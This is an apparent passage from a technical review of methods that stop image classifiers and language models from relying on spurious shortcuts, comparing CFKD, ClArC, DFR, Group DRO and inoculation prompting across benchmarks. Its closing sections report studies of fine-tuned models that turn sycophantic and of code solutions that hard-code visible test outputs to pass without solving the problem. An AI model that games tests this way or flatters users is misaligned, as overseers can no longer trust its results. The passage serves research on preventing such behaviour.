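| Follicles | 68.8% (−11.0) | 78.3% (+1.7) | 73.5% (−5.7) | 76.1% (−6.6) |

RR-ClArC was the least stable method, and on follicles it left the network worse than before correction. P-ClArC still improved on the uncorrected network in all five versions. CFKD uses no group labels, so its scores stayed the same. It beat the other methods everywhere except on Camelyon17.

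Group DRO lost less than a point on average. On smiling faces, its worst-group accuracy rose from 4.8% to 40.8%, although the labels for one of the two minority groups were mostly wrong. The scores probably depend heavily on chance, so this rise is not good evidence that bad labels help.

SpRAy's labels on Squares were almost perfect, so the two runs should have produced nearly the same scores, but RR-ClArC gained 7 points in one version and P-ClArC lost 9 in the other. If runs that should nearly match can differ by up to nine points, then CFKD's lead over the runner-up is clear in only two of its six wins, symmetric Squares (15 points) and symmetric smiling faces (11 points). The six wins together are still better evidence for CFKD than any one of the smaller leads.

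Better labels may be possible with a little more human work. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, start with a few confirmed examples of an artefact and compute its concept direction. They then score every other image by how far its activations point that way:

bias score = concept direction · activations

A person checks the highest-scoring images, corrects their labels, recomputes the direction and repeats the process. On smiling faces, just checking the 30 photographs in SpRAy's worst group would have removed its 24 errors. But someone still has to find the first few examples, and SpRAy failed at that step on four of the nine versions.

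### Choosing settings with two validation images per group

A group with two validation images can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. In the symmetric versions, one minority image changes average group accuracy by 12.5 points, while one of the 98 images in a majority group changes it by about 0.26 points. The settings that look best therefore depend largely on the four minority images.

Suppose a setting produces a network that gets half of each minority group right. It has a 0.5⁴, or about 6%, chance of classifying all four minority validation images correctly. A network that gets 90% of each group right has a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance, so it misclassifies at least one of the four about a third of the time.

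Trying more settings also makes it more likely that one will score well by luck. Delzer and Bender tried five strengths of weight decay for Group DRO. For P-ClArC, they searched up to 156 combinations of 13 layers, two classes, two formulas for the direction and three ways of summarising the activations. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one mediocre setting looked perfect would be 28% with five tries and almost 100% with 156. The real chances are lower because all the settings are tested on the same four images, but they still rise with the number of tries. This probably helps explain why Group DRO, with few settings to tune, was more consistent than RR-ClArC.

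Selecting by validation score led to several poor choices in the trial. On asymmetric hair colour, P-ClArC scored best on the validation set when applied at layer 1 but best on the test set at layer 6. On follicles, the chosen P-ClArC setting scored 76.6% on the test images, and changing only the formula for the direction would have given 81.1%. With SpRAy labels on smiling faces, the RR-ClArC network with the best validation score reached 57.0%, while the network ranked twelfth on validation would have done about as well as the best one with correct labels. RR-ClArC had therefore found a good correction despite the label errors in training, but errors in the validation set kept that network from being selected.

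Validation scores were sometimes useful. For RR-ClArC on symmetric Squares, they broadly followed the test scores, perhaps because two images can represent a simple group fairly well, though not one as varied as photographs of blond men.

Small validation sets look less harmful in earlier work. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) reports worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 89.8% with the full labelled validation set, 88.4% with a tenth of it and 86.2% with a twentieth. But the backgrounds in that set are balanced, so even a twentieth contains several images from each group. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) mentions seven minority examples after a cut to a twentieth, which allow eight possible accuracy scores for that group, compared with three when there are only two examples.

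*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 89.8% on Waterbirds with about 60 labelled reference images. That test changed only the number of images used for learning, so it does not show that 60 images are enough for choosing a model. A version that used no group labels for training or model selection reached 89.3%, but it too relied on a validation set that resembles the test set.

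Another option is to choose settings by overall error instead of group scores. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) compared the two approaches on learning problems with many groups. With 26,000 training points, choosing by the worst group's error improved that group's results. With 260, that error was so noisy that choosing by overall error was often more reliable. This finding doesn't transfer well to shortcuts, because overall accuracy on biased validation images favours a network that keeps the shortcut.

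*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* instead uses all the group labels for retraining and selects by worst-group accuracy on the retraining data. This approach would usually also have failed in Delzer and Bender's trial, because the network already classified every image in DFR's balanced set correctly.

The only real remedy is more minority images, but random sampling yields few of them. Each minority group in the symmetric versions makes up 1% of the data. Measuring a model's accuracy on one group with a standard error of about five points takes around 100 images from that group. Random sampling would require about 10,000 images to find that many, ten times the size of the whole dataset.

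### How fair the trial was

CFKD had more information than the other methods because its teacher was again a network trained on data without the spurious correlation. The teacher also evaluated 800 altered copies of the validation images, so CFKD avoided the selection problem that affected every other method. A team with unbiased data could have used some of it as a balanced set for DFR. However, Delzer and Bender ran only one round of CFKD and did not tune it extensively, so more rounds or tuning might have raised its scores.

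The comparison's rules put DFR at the greatest disadvantage. Its developers recommend retraining on images that the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method would have the same data. They acknowledge that this probably made DFR less effective. Holding images back would also have been difficult. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) recommends setting aside 5% of the data for the final layer if ordinary training can do without it. Here that would be 40 of the 800 images, with less than one image on average from each minority group.

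Group DRO normally trains a network from scratch. In this trial, it had to correct an already trained network that usually had almost no training error left, so it had little to reweight. The low scores of DFR and Group DRO are therefore weak support for Delzer and Bender's broader conclusion that explanation-based methods generally outperform the others. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC did perform better with the same network and the same few minority images, but this result may not hold when a developer can retrain from scratch or has held-out data.

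Starting from random weights may also have widened the gaps. Bender and colleagues compared DFR and CFKD on Camelyon17 using UNI, a large network pretrained on pathology images. When they trained only a final layer on top of UNI, average group accuracy was 70.6% before correction, 73.6% with DFR and 75.2% with CFKD. CFKD led DFR by 1.6 points, compared with 6.8 points when the model was a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. In their tests on Squares and smiling faces, DFR and RR-ClArC also improved quickly as the number of images grew, but stayed behind CFKD.

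The trial is also not independent, because Bender developed CFKD and Delzer co-authored the 2025 paper on it. Both papers give the same scores for CFKD, Group DRO and P-ClArC. Only DFR's scores changed much, falling from 71.9% to 63.2% on Camelyon17 and rising from 73.3% to 82.7% on follicles. The follicle network's accuracy before correction was 65.9% in the first paper and 72.5% in the second, so CFKD's gain there is 18 points from the first baseline or 11 from the second. However, Delzer and Bender prominently reported CFKD's failure on Camelyon17.

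CFKD's large gains on Squares and smiling faces are still good evidence that a reliable teacher can make up for missing minority examples. The ranking of the other four methods is much less certain, because each score comes from a single starting network and settings chosen on a handful of images. The problems with model selection and SpRAy labels apply regardless of who developed CFKD or how good its teacher was. A developer with eight minority examples would probably gain more from finding a few dozen others than from choosing between P-ClArC and RR-ClArC.

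## Whether a method that works on one task works on another

A developer usually has to choose a correction method from results on other people's datasets. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, built SubpopBench to compare methods on many datasets under the same rules. They ran 20 methods on 12 datasets of photographs, text, chest X-rays and clinical notes. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and then trained the best one with three random seeds. In total they trained more than 10,000 networks. (Bell and colleagues, who later used the same software, count 22 methods.)

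A spurious correlation is the main problem in only some of these datasets. In others, some classes are rare, some backgrounds or patient groups are rare in every class, or the test set contains kinds of image that never occur in training. The methods consistently raised worst-group accuracy when the problem was a spurious correlation or a rare class. They helped little when backgrounds or patient groups were rare in every class, and not at all when the test images were of kinds missing from training.

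Yang and colleagues found that rebalancing only the data for the final layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets with spurious correlations and 11.9 points on those with rare classes. Accuracy for the worst group did not change on datasets with rare backgrounds and fell by 0.4 points on those with unseen backgrounds. DFR, which retrains the final layer on balanced groups, is therefore unlikely to help with every kind of uneven accuracy.

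### Rankings that change with the dataset

Bell and colleagues compared the published SubpopBench scores across datasets and found that methods often rank differently from one dataset to another. DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, at 91.0%, but the second lowest on NICO++, at 23.7%. NICO++ contains photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. Across all methods, scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. Even scores on Waterbirds and the hair-colour task were only mildly positively correlated.

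DFR probably failed on NICO++ because a set with equal numbers of images from every group would be tiny. The dataset has 360 groups, from 60 classes and six contexts, and at least one group has no training images. Yang and colleagues also ran the methods without group labels, so DFR could balance only the classes. It then scored 38.0% on NICO++, the highest of any method. The disagreement between the two datasets therefore depends on whether the methods receive group labels.

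The NICO++ scores are also imprecise. The test set has 17,483 images, or about 49 per group on average, and some groups must be much smaller. With group labels, four methods scored exactly 40.0% in every run, which suggests that the worst group has perhaps five or ten images. In a group of five, one more correct answer would raise the score by 20 points.

The best method on Waterbirds is also unsettled. Yang and colleagues published scores from models they had selected by test-set accuracy, to show the best each method could do. When Bell and colleagues reran the methods and selected models by validation accuracy, LISA, which blends pairs of training examples, scored highest, at 87.0%. Scores for a single method also vary between studies. Group DRO scored 91.4% in the original work by Sagawa and colleagues, 78.6% in SubpopBench, 84.8% in the rerun and 86.3% in Alavi's 2026 comparison. This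 13-point range is wider than the gap between many of the methods.

Some of the variation may come from the starting network, which can matter as much as the correction. Yang and colleagues trained a vision transformer on Waterbirds, starting from different pretrained weights. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.2% after pretraining on standard ImageNet, 69.9% after a larger version of ImageNet, and 82.7% after 3.6 billion Instagram photographs. DFR raised the standard ImageNet network to 80.4%, slightly less than the Instagram network reached without correction. The amount of pretraining data alone doesn't explain the gain, because two networks pretrained on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images reached only about 40% with ordinary training.

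Alavi ran a more recent check, using the same pretrained ResNet-50 and optimiser for every method. The Spawrious columns refer to the benchmark's hard versions.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | Hair colour | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| JTT | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% | 53.7% | 26.6% |
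| ShortcutProbe | 85.6% | 88.5% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 32.7% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 40.2% |
| DFR | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 71.9% | 44.1% |

DFR and Group DRO beat ordinary training on all five tasks. ShortcutProbe worked well on the first three but did not improve results on Spawrious, and JTT made results worse on the many-to-many version. ShortcutProbe and JTT both rely on finding examples that contradict the shortcut, and the Spawrious training images contain none. The one-to-one version has some images of dogs on a neutral beach, which Group DRO can weight more heavily. A developer could have predicted these failures by checking what each method requires, but not from the methods' success on Waterbirds.

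The choice of measure can also change which method looks best. In SubpopBench, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on hair colour from 62.6% to 89.0%, but the lowest precision for any class fell from 76.4% to 61.5%. Precision is the share of a model's predictions for a class that are correct. Yang and colleagues found this trade-off on several datasets. It matters in medicine, where low precision can mean many false alarms.

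### Three tests of a benchmark

If two benchmarks disagree, one of them may be measuring something other than resistance to shortcuts. Bell and colleagues propose three tests for a useful benchmark:

- Ordinary training should fail, meaning that its accuracy should differ between groups.
- Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- The benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and less like dissimilar ones.

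The third test needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues use a statistic called K, which compares two networks on the group where accuracy is worst. One has ordinary training, and the other trains with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size:

K = log [P(correct labels | images, reweighted network) / P(correct labels | images, ordinary network)]

Suppose the worst group is a single image, and the reweighted network gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 while the ordinary network gives it 0.2. Then K is ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39. A high K means the spurious correlation makes the task much harder for an ordinary network. A K near zero means reweighting makes little difference to the worst group's results, and a negative K means it makes them worse.

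They then measured how quickly each benchmark's agreement with other benchmarks declined as the difference in K grew. The last column below gives this rate, which should be clearly positive for a valid benchmark. The two middle columns are standard deviations in percentage points. Citybirds is a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and MetaShift contains cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors.

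| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Decline in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
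| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG fails all three tests. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants pass the first two but fail the third. The boundary between passing and failing is partly a matter of judgement, since MetaShift passes even though its spread between methods is about the same as that of Animals vs. Plants.

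K seems fairly stable. Replacing the reweighted network with one trained by Group DRO gave values that correlated at 0.97 with the originals, and changing the learning rate or batch size made little difference. But K measures only the harm that a particular correction can undo. In Waterbirds-100%, where every bird has the matching background, reweighting by group can only balance the classes. K would probably be close to zero there, even though the shortcut is stronger than in the standard version.

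MultiNLI may be a milder case of the same problem. Sagawa and colleagues found that upsampling, which is equivalent to reweighting on average, did not help on MultiNLI, while Group DRO did. Bell and colleagues also found Group DRO to be the best method there. The low K could therefore mean that reweighting fails on this task, even though the negation words mislead the model. The close match between the two versions of K counts against this explanation, but it covers all the datasets together, so MultiNLI could be an exception.

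### Choosing a method from the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues advise developers to calculate K for their own data, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that did best on it. They tested this by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the developer's own. The table compares the resulting worst-group accuracy with that of Group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and resampling, which had the best average over the valid ones.

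| Worst-group accuracy | Group DRO | Resampling | Best method on closest benchmark | Lead over the better of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.79% | 85.57% | 86.68% | +1.11 |
| Dollar Street | 58.65% | 58.81% | 59.25% | +0.44 |
| Hair colour | 87.22% | 85.37% | 87.41% | +0.19 |
| Coloured digits | 70.83% | 70.99% | 71.09% | +0.10 |
| NICO++ | 33.33% | 35.56% | 35.56% | 0.00 |
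| CheXpert | 71.82% | 74.21% | 73.95% | −0.26 |
| Citybirds | 89.46% | 88.16% | 88.52% | −0.94 |
| MetaShift | 75.90% | 80.00% | 72.31% | −7.69 |
| **Mean** | 71.50% | 72.33% | 71.85% | |

The closest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, but one of the five was a tie and three were wins by less than half a point. The loss on MetaShift was larger than all the wins combined. On average, simply using resampling everywhere did half a point better. (The comparison may slightly favour the two averages, which seem to include scores from the dataset under test.)

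The loss on MetaShift shows that the closest valid benchmark can still be quite different, which is one weakness of the advice. MetaShift has a K of 0.18, and its nearest match was the coloured digits, at 0.80. Another weakness appears even when two datasets match closely. Citybirds has the same K, group sizes and birds as Waterbirds, so the advice should work almost perfectly. Yet LISA, the best method on Waterbirds, scored 88.5% on Citybirds, two points behind the best method there. If the top method changes between near copies of a dataset, small differences at the top of a ranking are a poor guide to which method will do best on another task.

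Their narrower recommendation, to leave invalid benchmarks out of the average, has somewhat better support. Resampling beat Group DRO on six of nine datasets, though several of these margins were also small. Bell and colleagues also found that Group DRO, resampling, reweighting and CRT (which retrains the final layer on balanced data) all scored highly and varied little between benchmarks. Choosing any of these is probably safer than choosing the method that did best on one similar dataset.

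### Two shortcuts in the same images

Most of these benchmarks label only one spurious feature, but real data often contain several. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars with two, the background and an object beside the car, and assembled each image from three photograph collections. Sedans and hatchbacks count as urban cars, and trucks and vans as country cars. The backgrounds are also either urban, such as alleys, or country, such as forest roads.

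Each spurious feature matches the car in 95% of the 8,000 training images, independently of the other. Both match in 90.25% of images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25% (20 images). The test set is balanced.

Li and colleagues report three drops in accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy, which would mostly reflect the images in which both features mislead. They measure how far accuracy falls from its level on the usual mix of groups when only the background misleads, when only the object does, and when both do.

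| | Accuracy on usual mix | Drop: background misleads | Drop: object misleads | Drop: both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6% | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| JTT, first network trained for 1 epoch | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, first network trained for 2 epochs | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
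| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| DFR, both labels | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| Subsetting, both labels | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

CutMix is a standard technique for improving accuracy that pastes part of one training image into another. It reduced the object drop but tripled the background drop. Methods with labels for only one feature behaved similarly. Li and colleagues tested four such methods, once with background labels and once with object labels, and the drop for the unlabelled feature grew in all eight cases.

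JTT switched from one shortcut to the other depending on when its first network stopped training. After one epoch, that network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. The one-epoch network's errors therefore mainly identify images with a misleading background, while the two-epoch network's errors give more information about the object. No single stopping point would reveal both features on a dataset like this one.

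The same eight cases also support Alavi's explanation that a corrected feature may have been offsetting another misleading one. If so, correcting one shortcut can hurt some groups but should not hurt the worst one. In all eight cases, accuracy rose on images where both features mislead. With background labels, for example, Group DRO raised it from 29.3% to 39.5%. A developer who cares most about the worst group would therefore still benefit from correcting only one shortcut.

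Small drops in accuracy can also be misleading. Subsetting had only a small drop, but its accuracy on the usual mix was just 71.1%. It cuts all eight groups to the size of the smallest, which leaves about 80 of the 8,000 images, so the network did almost equally badly on every group.

Alavi's 2026 results partly replicate these findings. JTT again reduced the background drop on UrbanCars but increased the object drop, this time to 16.4 points. The DFR results differ sharply: with both labels, DFR correctly classified about 44.5% of images with two misleading features in the original study, but its worst-group accuracy was 86.9% in the later one. A likely reason is the data used to retrain the final layer. Alavi describes DFR as using labelled validation images, which are balanced in UrbanCars, whereas the training set has only 20 images with two misleading features.

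### Watermarks, textures and backgrounds in ImageNet

UrbanCars is artificial, so Li and colleagues also looked for several shortcuts in ImageNet. In their ImageNet-W test set, every validation image has a transparent watermark at its centre, like the one on the carton photographs. Across the models they tested, the watermark lowered overall accuracy by 10.7 points on average and raised accuracy on cartons by 26.7. Even CLIP, which was trained on captioned web images and not ImageNet, gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. Its training data probably included similar marks, since the researchers found watermarked cartons in a public collection used to train some versions of CLIP.

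One study combined ImageNet-W with existing tests of reliance on texture and background, and found that most corrections improved some results and worsened others. One large pretrained network lost 19.8 points on drawings, cartoons and other renditions of the objects, compared with 50.4 for a network with ordinary training, but it lost 10.4 points on the background test, compared with 5.4 for ordinary training.

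Many of the other side effects are too small to count as evidence. Several methods increased the background drop by less than half a point. The carton results come from only 50 validation photographs, so the rise from 30 to 36 points after the texture correction amounts to three photographs. The main evidence that correcting one shortcut can strengthen another therefore comes from UrbanCars, where the changes are much larger.

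Three of the four methods that guess which examples are in the minority had little effect on ImageNet. JTT, for instance, changed the accuracy drop on watermarked images from 25.4 points to 26.4. The fourth, EIIL, increased the drop to 33.5 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 76.4% to 71.6%. JTT's gains on Waterbirds did not carry over to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and no simple split between majority and minority examples.

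### Correcting several shortcuts at once

Li and colleagues propose a remedy called Last Layer Ensemble for cases where the developer knows what kinds of shortcut the data contain but has no labels for them. It works as follows:

1. Create altered copies of the training images for each shortcut, such as copies with swapped backgrounds or added watermarks.
2. Train a separate final layer on each kind of copy, and one on the originals. All of them share the same earlier layers.
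3. Train another small classifier to recognise which kind of alteration an image has.
4. For a new image, combine the final layers' answers, giving more weight to the layer whose alteration the image seems to have.

Separate layers are useful because the alterations can interfere with one another. For example, changing an image's texture can make a watermark stand out more.

On UrbanCars, the ensemble kept accuracy on the usual mix at 96.7% and reduced the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. On ImageNet, it reduced the watermark drop from 25.4 points to 6.2 and the background drop from 5.2 to 3.8. When Li and colleagues replaced the fourth step with an equal average of the final layers, the watermark drop rose to 17.8 points.

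The ensemble's results are strong, but it had an advantage over most of the other methods because the alterations in its image copies closely resembled the changes in the test images. On UrbanCars, the researchers could make exact swaps of backgrounds and objects because they had assembled the images themselves.

Alavi tested how much such exact alterations matter. His method, PEEL, tries candidate edits, keeps those that change the network's output most without changing the true class, and retrains on the edited images. On UrbanCars, its worst-group accuracy was 94.1% with exact edits and 72.0% with edits from an image generator, compared with 86.9% for DFR. The generator rarely damaged the main object, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits had changed the background to the other type.

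Edits that damage the core feature do more harm. Alavi corrected only the background in the watermarked bird photographs and made 5% of the edits faulty by swapping in a bird of the other class. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

His linear model also gives a condition for when correcting some of the shortcuts is enough. If a feature agrees with the class in a share p of training examples, its strength is log(p / (1 − p)). Every group comes out right when

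strength of the core feature > sum of the strengths of the uncorrected spurious features

A feature that matches the class 95% of the time has a strength of log(19) = 2.94. With two such spurious features, as in UrbanCars, the core feature would need a strength above 5.89 to outweigh them, so it would have to match the class in more than 99.7% of examples. If a correction removes one of them, the core feature only has to match in more than 95%. A developer who can't correct every spurious feature should therefore start with the strongest.

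Real networks followed this pattern only roughly. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs with four added features: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the class in 95% of images. Worst-group accuracy was 0% with ordinary training and 70.9% after correcting all four. But accuracy fell by 8.5 points in groups where the model predicted no change, probably because the network had been using the shortcuts to correctly classify animals it could not otherwise recognise.

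Group labels helped much less in this experiment. Group DRO reached 34.4% and DFR 43.6%. With 4,000 training images per class, the expected number in which all four features are misleading is 4,000 × 0.05⁴ = 0.025, so the worst groups were almost certainly empty. Each additional shortcut doubles the number of groups and makes the rarest group rarer.

Correcting one set of shortcuts did not protect against others either. With eight added features, Alavi corrected four and tested groups in which only the other four could mislead the network. Accuracy in those groups fell by 42.4 points on average. This is direct evidence against the idea that a correction teaches a network to ignore spurious features in general.

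### Transformers and shortcuts of different strengths

In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to correct several shortcuts in transformers without knowing what they are. They added watermarks of varying size, colour and position to ImageNet-9, a set of nine broad ImageNet classes, and trained a large vision transformer on it. The network relied more on backgrounds than on watermarks. Training on images with both features gave results between those for either feature alone. They conclude that removing a weak shortcut without knowing about a strong one could make the network rely more on the strong one.

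Their method trains two networks of the same design. The first has an extra penalty for confident wrong answers, because relying on a shortcut often produces overconfidence. The second learns from the true labels and the first network's probabilities. While training the second network, the method hides a random 10% to 20% of the positions in its attention weights, which control how much the network draws on each part of the image. It also pushes the remaining weights towards those of the first network. A final step adjusts the second network's probabilities to match how often it is right.

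| Accuracy on ImageNet-9 with watermarks | Ordinary images | Random backgrounds | Random watermarks | Both random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.0% | 77.1% | 73.6% | 74.2% |
| JTT | 98.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| First network only | 97.5% | 79.5% | 80.7% | 77.9% |
| Full method | 97.8% | 80.2% | 80.4% | 78.7% |

MiMu raised accuracy on the altered images by 3 to 7 points, while none of the nine methods that Zhao and colleagues compared it with changed accuracy by more than 0.6 points. But when both features were random, accuracy with MiMu was still 19 points lower than on ordinary images, compared with 24 points lower before correction.

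The first network alone achieved most of the improvement, and so did the second network when its teacher lacked the extra penalty. Either half of the method may be helping with unfamiliar images through general regularisation rather than by removing particular shortcuts, but the tests cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The method also had mixed results on text. One task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, using test pairs that shared most of their words whether or not their meanings matched. Accuracy rose from 23.2% to 54.6% on pairs with different meanings but fell from 85.2% to 69.8% on pairs with the same meaning, so the average of the two rose from 54.2% to 62.2%. An older method that gives less weight to examples with obvious word overlap averaged 69.9%, but it requires knowing about the overlap in advance.

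### Slower features, more groups and more classes

Waterbirds and the hair-colour task are simple in another way, as both have two classes and a spurious feature that networks learn very early. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) trained more than 5,000 networks to test eight methods under harder conditions. They introduced two four-class datasets, SpuCoAnimals with 8 groups and SpuCoSun with 16.

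SpuCoSun has two versions, which differ in how much the spurious feature varies. Networks learn this feature quickly when it varies little and later when it varies more, but in both versions they learn it before the core feature.

| Worst-group accuracy | Fast spurious feature | Slow spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| JTT | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 66.3% | 62.2% |
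| EIIL | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| DFR | 68.2% | 67.3% |
| Group balancing | 64.4% | 69.9% |

JTT, SPARE and EIIL infer the groups from a partly trained network, while DFR and group balancing use group labels. When the shortcut was a feature that networks learn quickly, JTT came within a point of group balancing. When it was one they learn slowly, JTT was 14 points behind, probably because its first network's errors no longer picked out the right images. SPARE also did worse with the slow feature, but EIIL did not, so the conclusion that slow features are harder for methods that infer groups holds for two of the three. A developer who can't tell how early a network learns the shortcut has good reason to prefer methods that use group labels.

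Even with labels, Joshi and colleagues found that every method struggled to close the gap between worst-group and average accuracy when there were more groups. With more classes, raising worst-group accuracy tended to lower average accuracy more. On the slow version of SpuCoSun, group balancing raised worst-group accuracy by 41 points but lowered average accuracy from 96.0% to 79.1%. By comparison, Group DRO lowered average accuracy by only 3.5 points in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds.

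Settings matter more in these conditions too. Joshi and colleagues report that a poor choice of settings, even from a carefully selected range, could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 70 points. For methods that infer groups, they recommend checking the inferred groups against labelled examples before training the final network, which reduces the computation needed to search for good settings by a factor of about 100.

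Yang and colleagues found that developers without group labels can stop training when accuracy on the worst class is highest, a method that worked on most of their 12 datasets. Worst-group accuracy was on average 2.4 points lower than at the best possible stopping point, compared with 10.2 points lower when stopping by overall accuracy. On hair colour, the gaps were 5.0 and 18.6 points.

But this rule also depends on the dataset. It can work when the shortcut does the most harm in one class, as in the hair-colour task, where the rarest group belongs to the smaller class. In the earlier example with groups of 490, 10, 10 and 490 images, a network that uses only the background scores 98% on both classes, so worst-class accuracy on validation data with the same proportions would not reveal the shortcut.

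## Correcting shortcuts in language models

Most of the benchmarks so far test image classifiers, but language models take shortcuts too. Researchers can study these shortcuts through fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset for one task. They fine-tune the model on data in which a known spurious feature accompanies the right answer, then test it on data in which the feature doesn't.

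### A restaurant-review task with a reversed test

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to read restaurant reviews and predict the customer's rating, from 0 to 4. Each prompt also lists the topics the review mentions, such as "food" or "ambiance". The core feature is the opinion in the review, and the spurious feature is a mention of ambiance. Wichers and colleagues filtered the training data so that every review mentioning ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4 and every other review had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. In the test data, reviews that mention ambiance have the lower ratings.

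A model that used only the ambiance tag could separate high ratings from low ones in training, but it would have to guess between 3 and 4. It would always be wrong in a fully reversed test. Wichers and colleagues averaged the accuracies for the five ratings so that the most common rating could not dominate the score.

With no exceptions to reweight in the training data, a developer who knows about the correlation has to use that knowledge in another way.

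### Asking for the shortcut during training

Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and drops the request afterwards. On the review task, it works as follows:

1. Add an instruction to every training prompt to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance. Leave the reviews and ratings unchanged.
2. Fine-tune the model as usual.
3. Test it without the instruction.

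In a companion paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest that inoculation works because a prompt asking for high ratings for ambiance makes those ratings less surprising to the model, so training does less to change how it behaves without the instruction. They tested this by teaching a model that one named persona writes in capitals and another speaks Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them.

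Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on the reviews and averaged results over at least ten training runs. They compared models trained with six inoculation prompts against the original model, ordinary fine-tuning, and a model trained on reviews without the correlation. Another baseline, Pure Tuning, Safe Testing (PTST), keeps the training prompts unchanged and adds an instruction against the shortcut at test time.

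The best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning had lost to the spurious correlation. Even the worst prompt did substantially better than PTST, which made little difference. Inoculation also beat every baseline in a version where food was the spurious feature and the prompts did not list topics, so its benefit does not depend on tags that make the feature obvious.

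When a test reverses the spurious correlation, a model can score higher by overcorrecting. The inoculated models show no clear sign of this, since they still did worse than the model trained without the correlation. A balanced test would show whether they overcorrected.

Prompts that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, did much worse than prompts that named ambiance, so simply using different prompts in training and testing can't explain most of the benefit. It may explain some of it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites later work that attributes part of inoculation's effect to using any fixed prompt in training.

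### Choosing the wording

Wichers and colleagues propose choosing an inoculation prompt by how strongly it brings out the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning. The correlation between this strength and the prompt's effectiveness was 0.90 on the review task, 0.69 for toxic replies on Reddit, and 0.57 on both a mathematics task and a coding task.

These figures include neutral and irrelevant prompts, which neither elicit the behaviour nor inoculate against it. The 0.90 therefore partly reflects the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts, and may overstate how well the test ranks relevant prompts against each other. The test also failed for Qwen 2 7B, a model without instruction training. None of the prompts made it write the unwanted kind of code, although some worked well as inoculation.

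Small changes in an instruction's wording can affect how well it works. In the mathematics task, training on examples in which the user's answer was always right made Gemma 2B Instruct sycophantic, so it agreed with wrong answers too. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. On the review task, specific instructions about which reviews to rate higher worked better than vague ones. Developers should therefore test several wordings, which requires test data without the shortcut.

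### Code that passes only the visible tests

Wichers and colleagues also trained Qwen 2 7B on short Python problems. Each prompt describes a function and shows one test that it must pass. The training solutions hard-code the test's expected output, so they pass the visible test without solving the problem. A solution counts as correct only if it also passes two hidden tests.

When every training solution used a cheat, all four inoculation prompts beat PTST over five training runs, and two of them produced more correct solutions than the original model. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the model still learned from these solutions how to use Python syntax and follow instructions. When half of the training solutions were correct, all four prompts improved on the original model. Four instructions unrelated to cheating did much worse.

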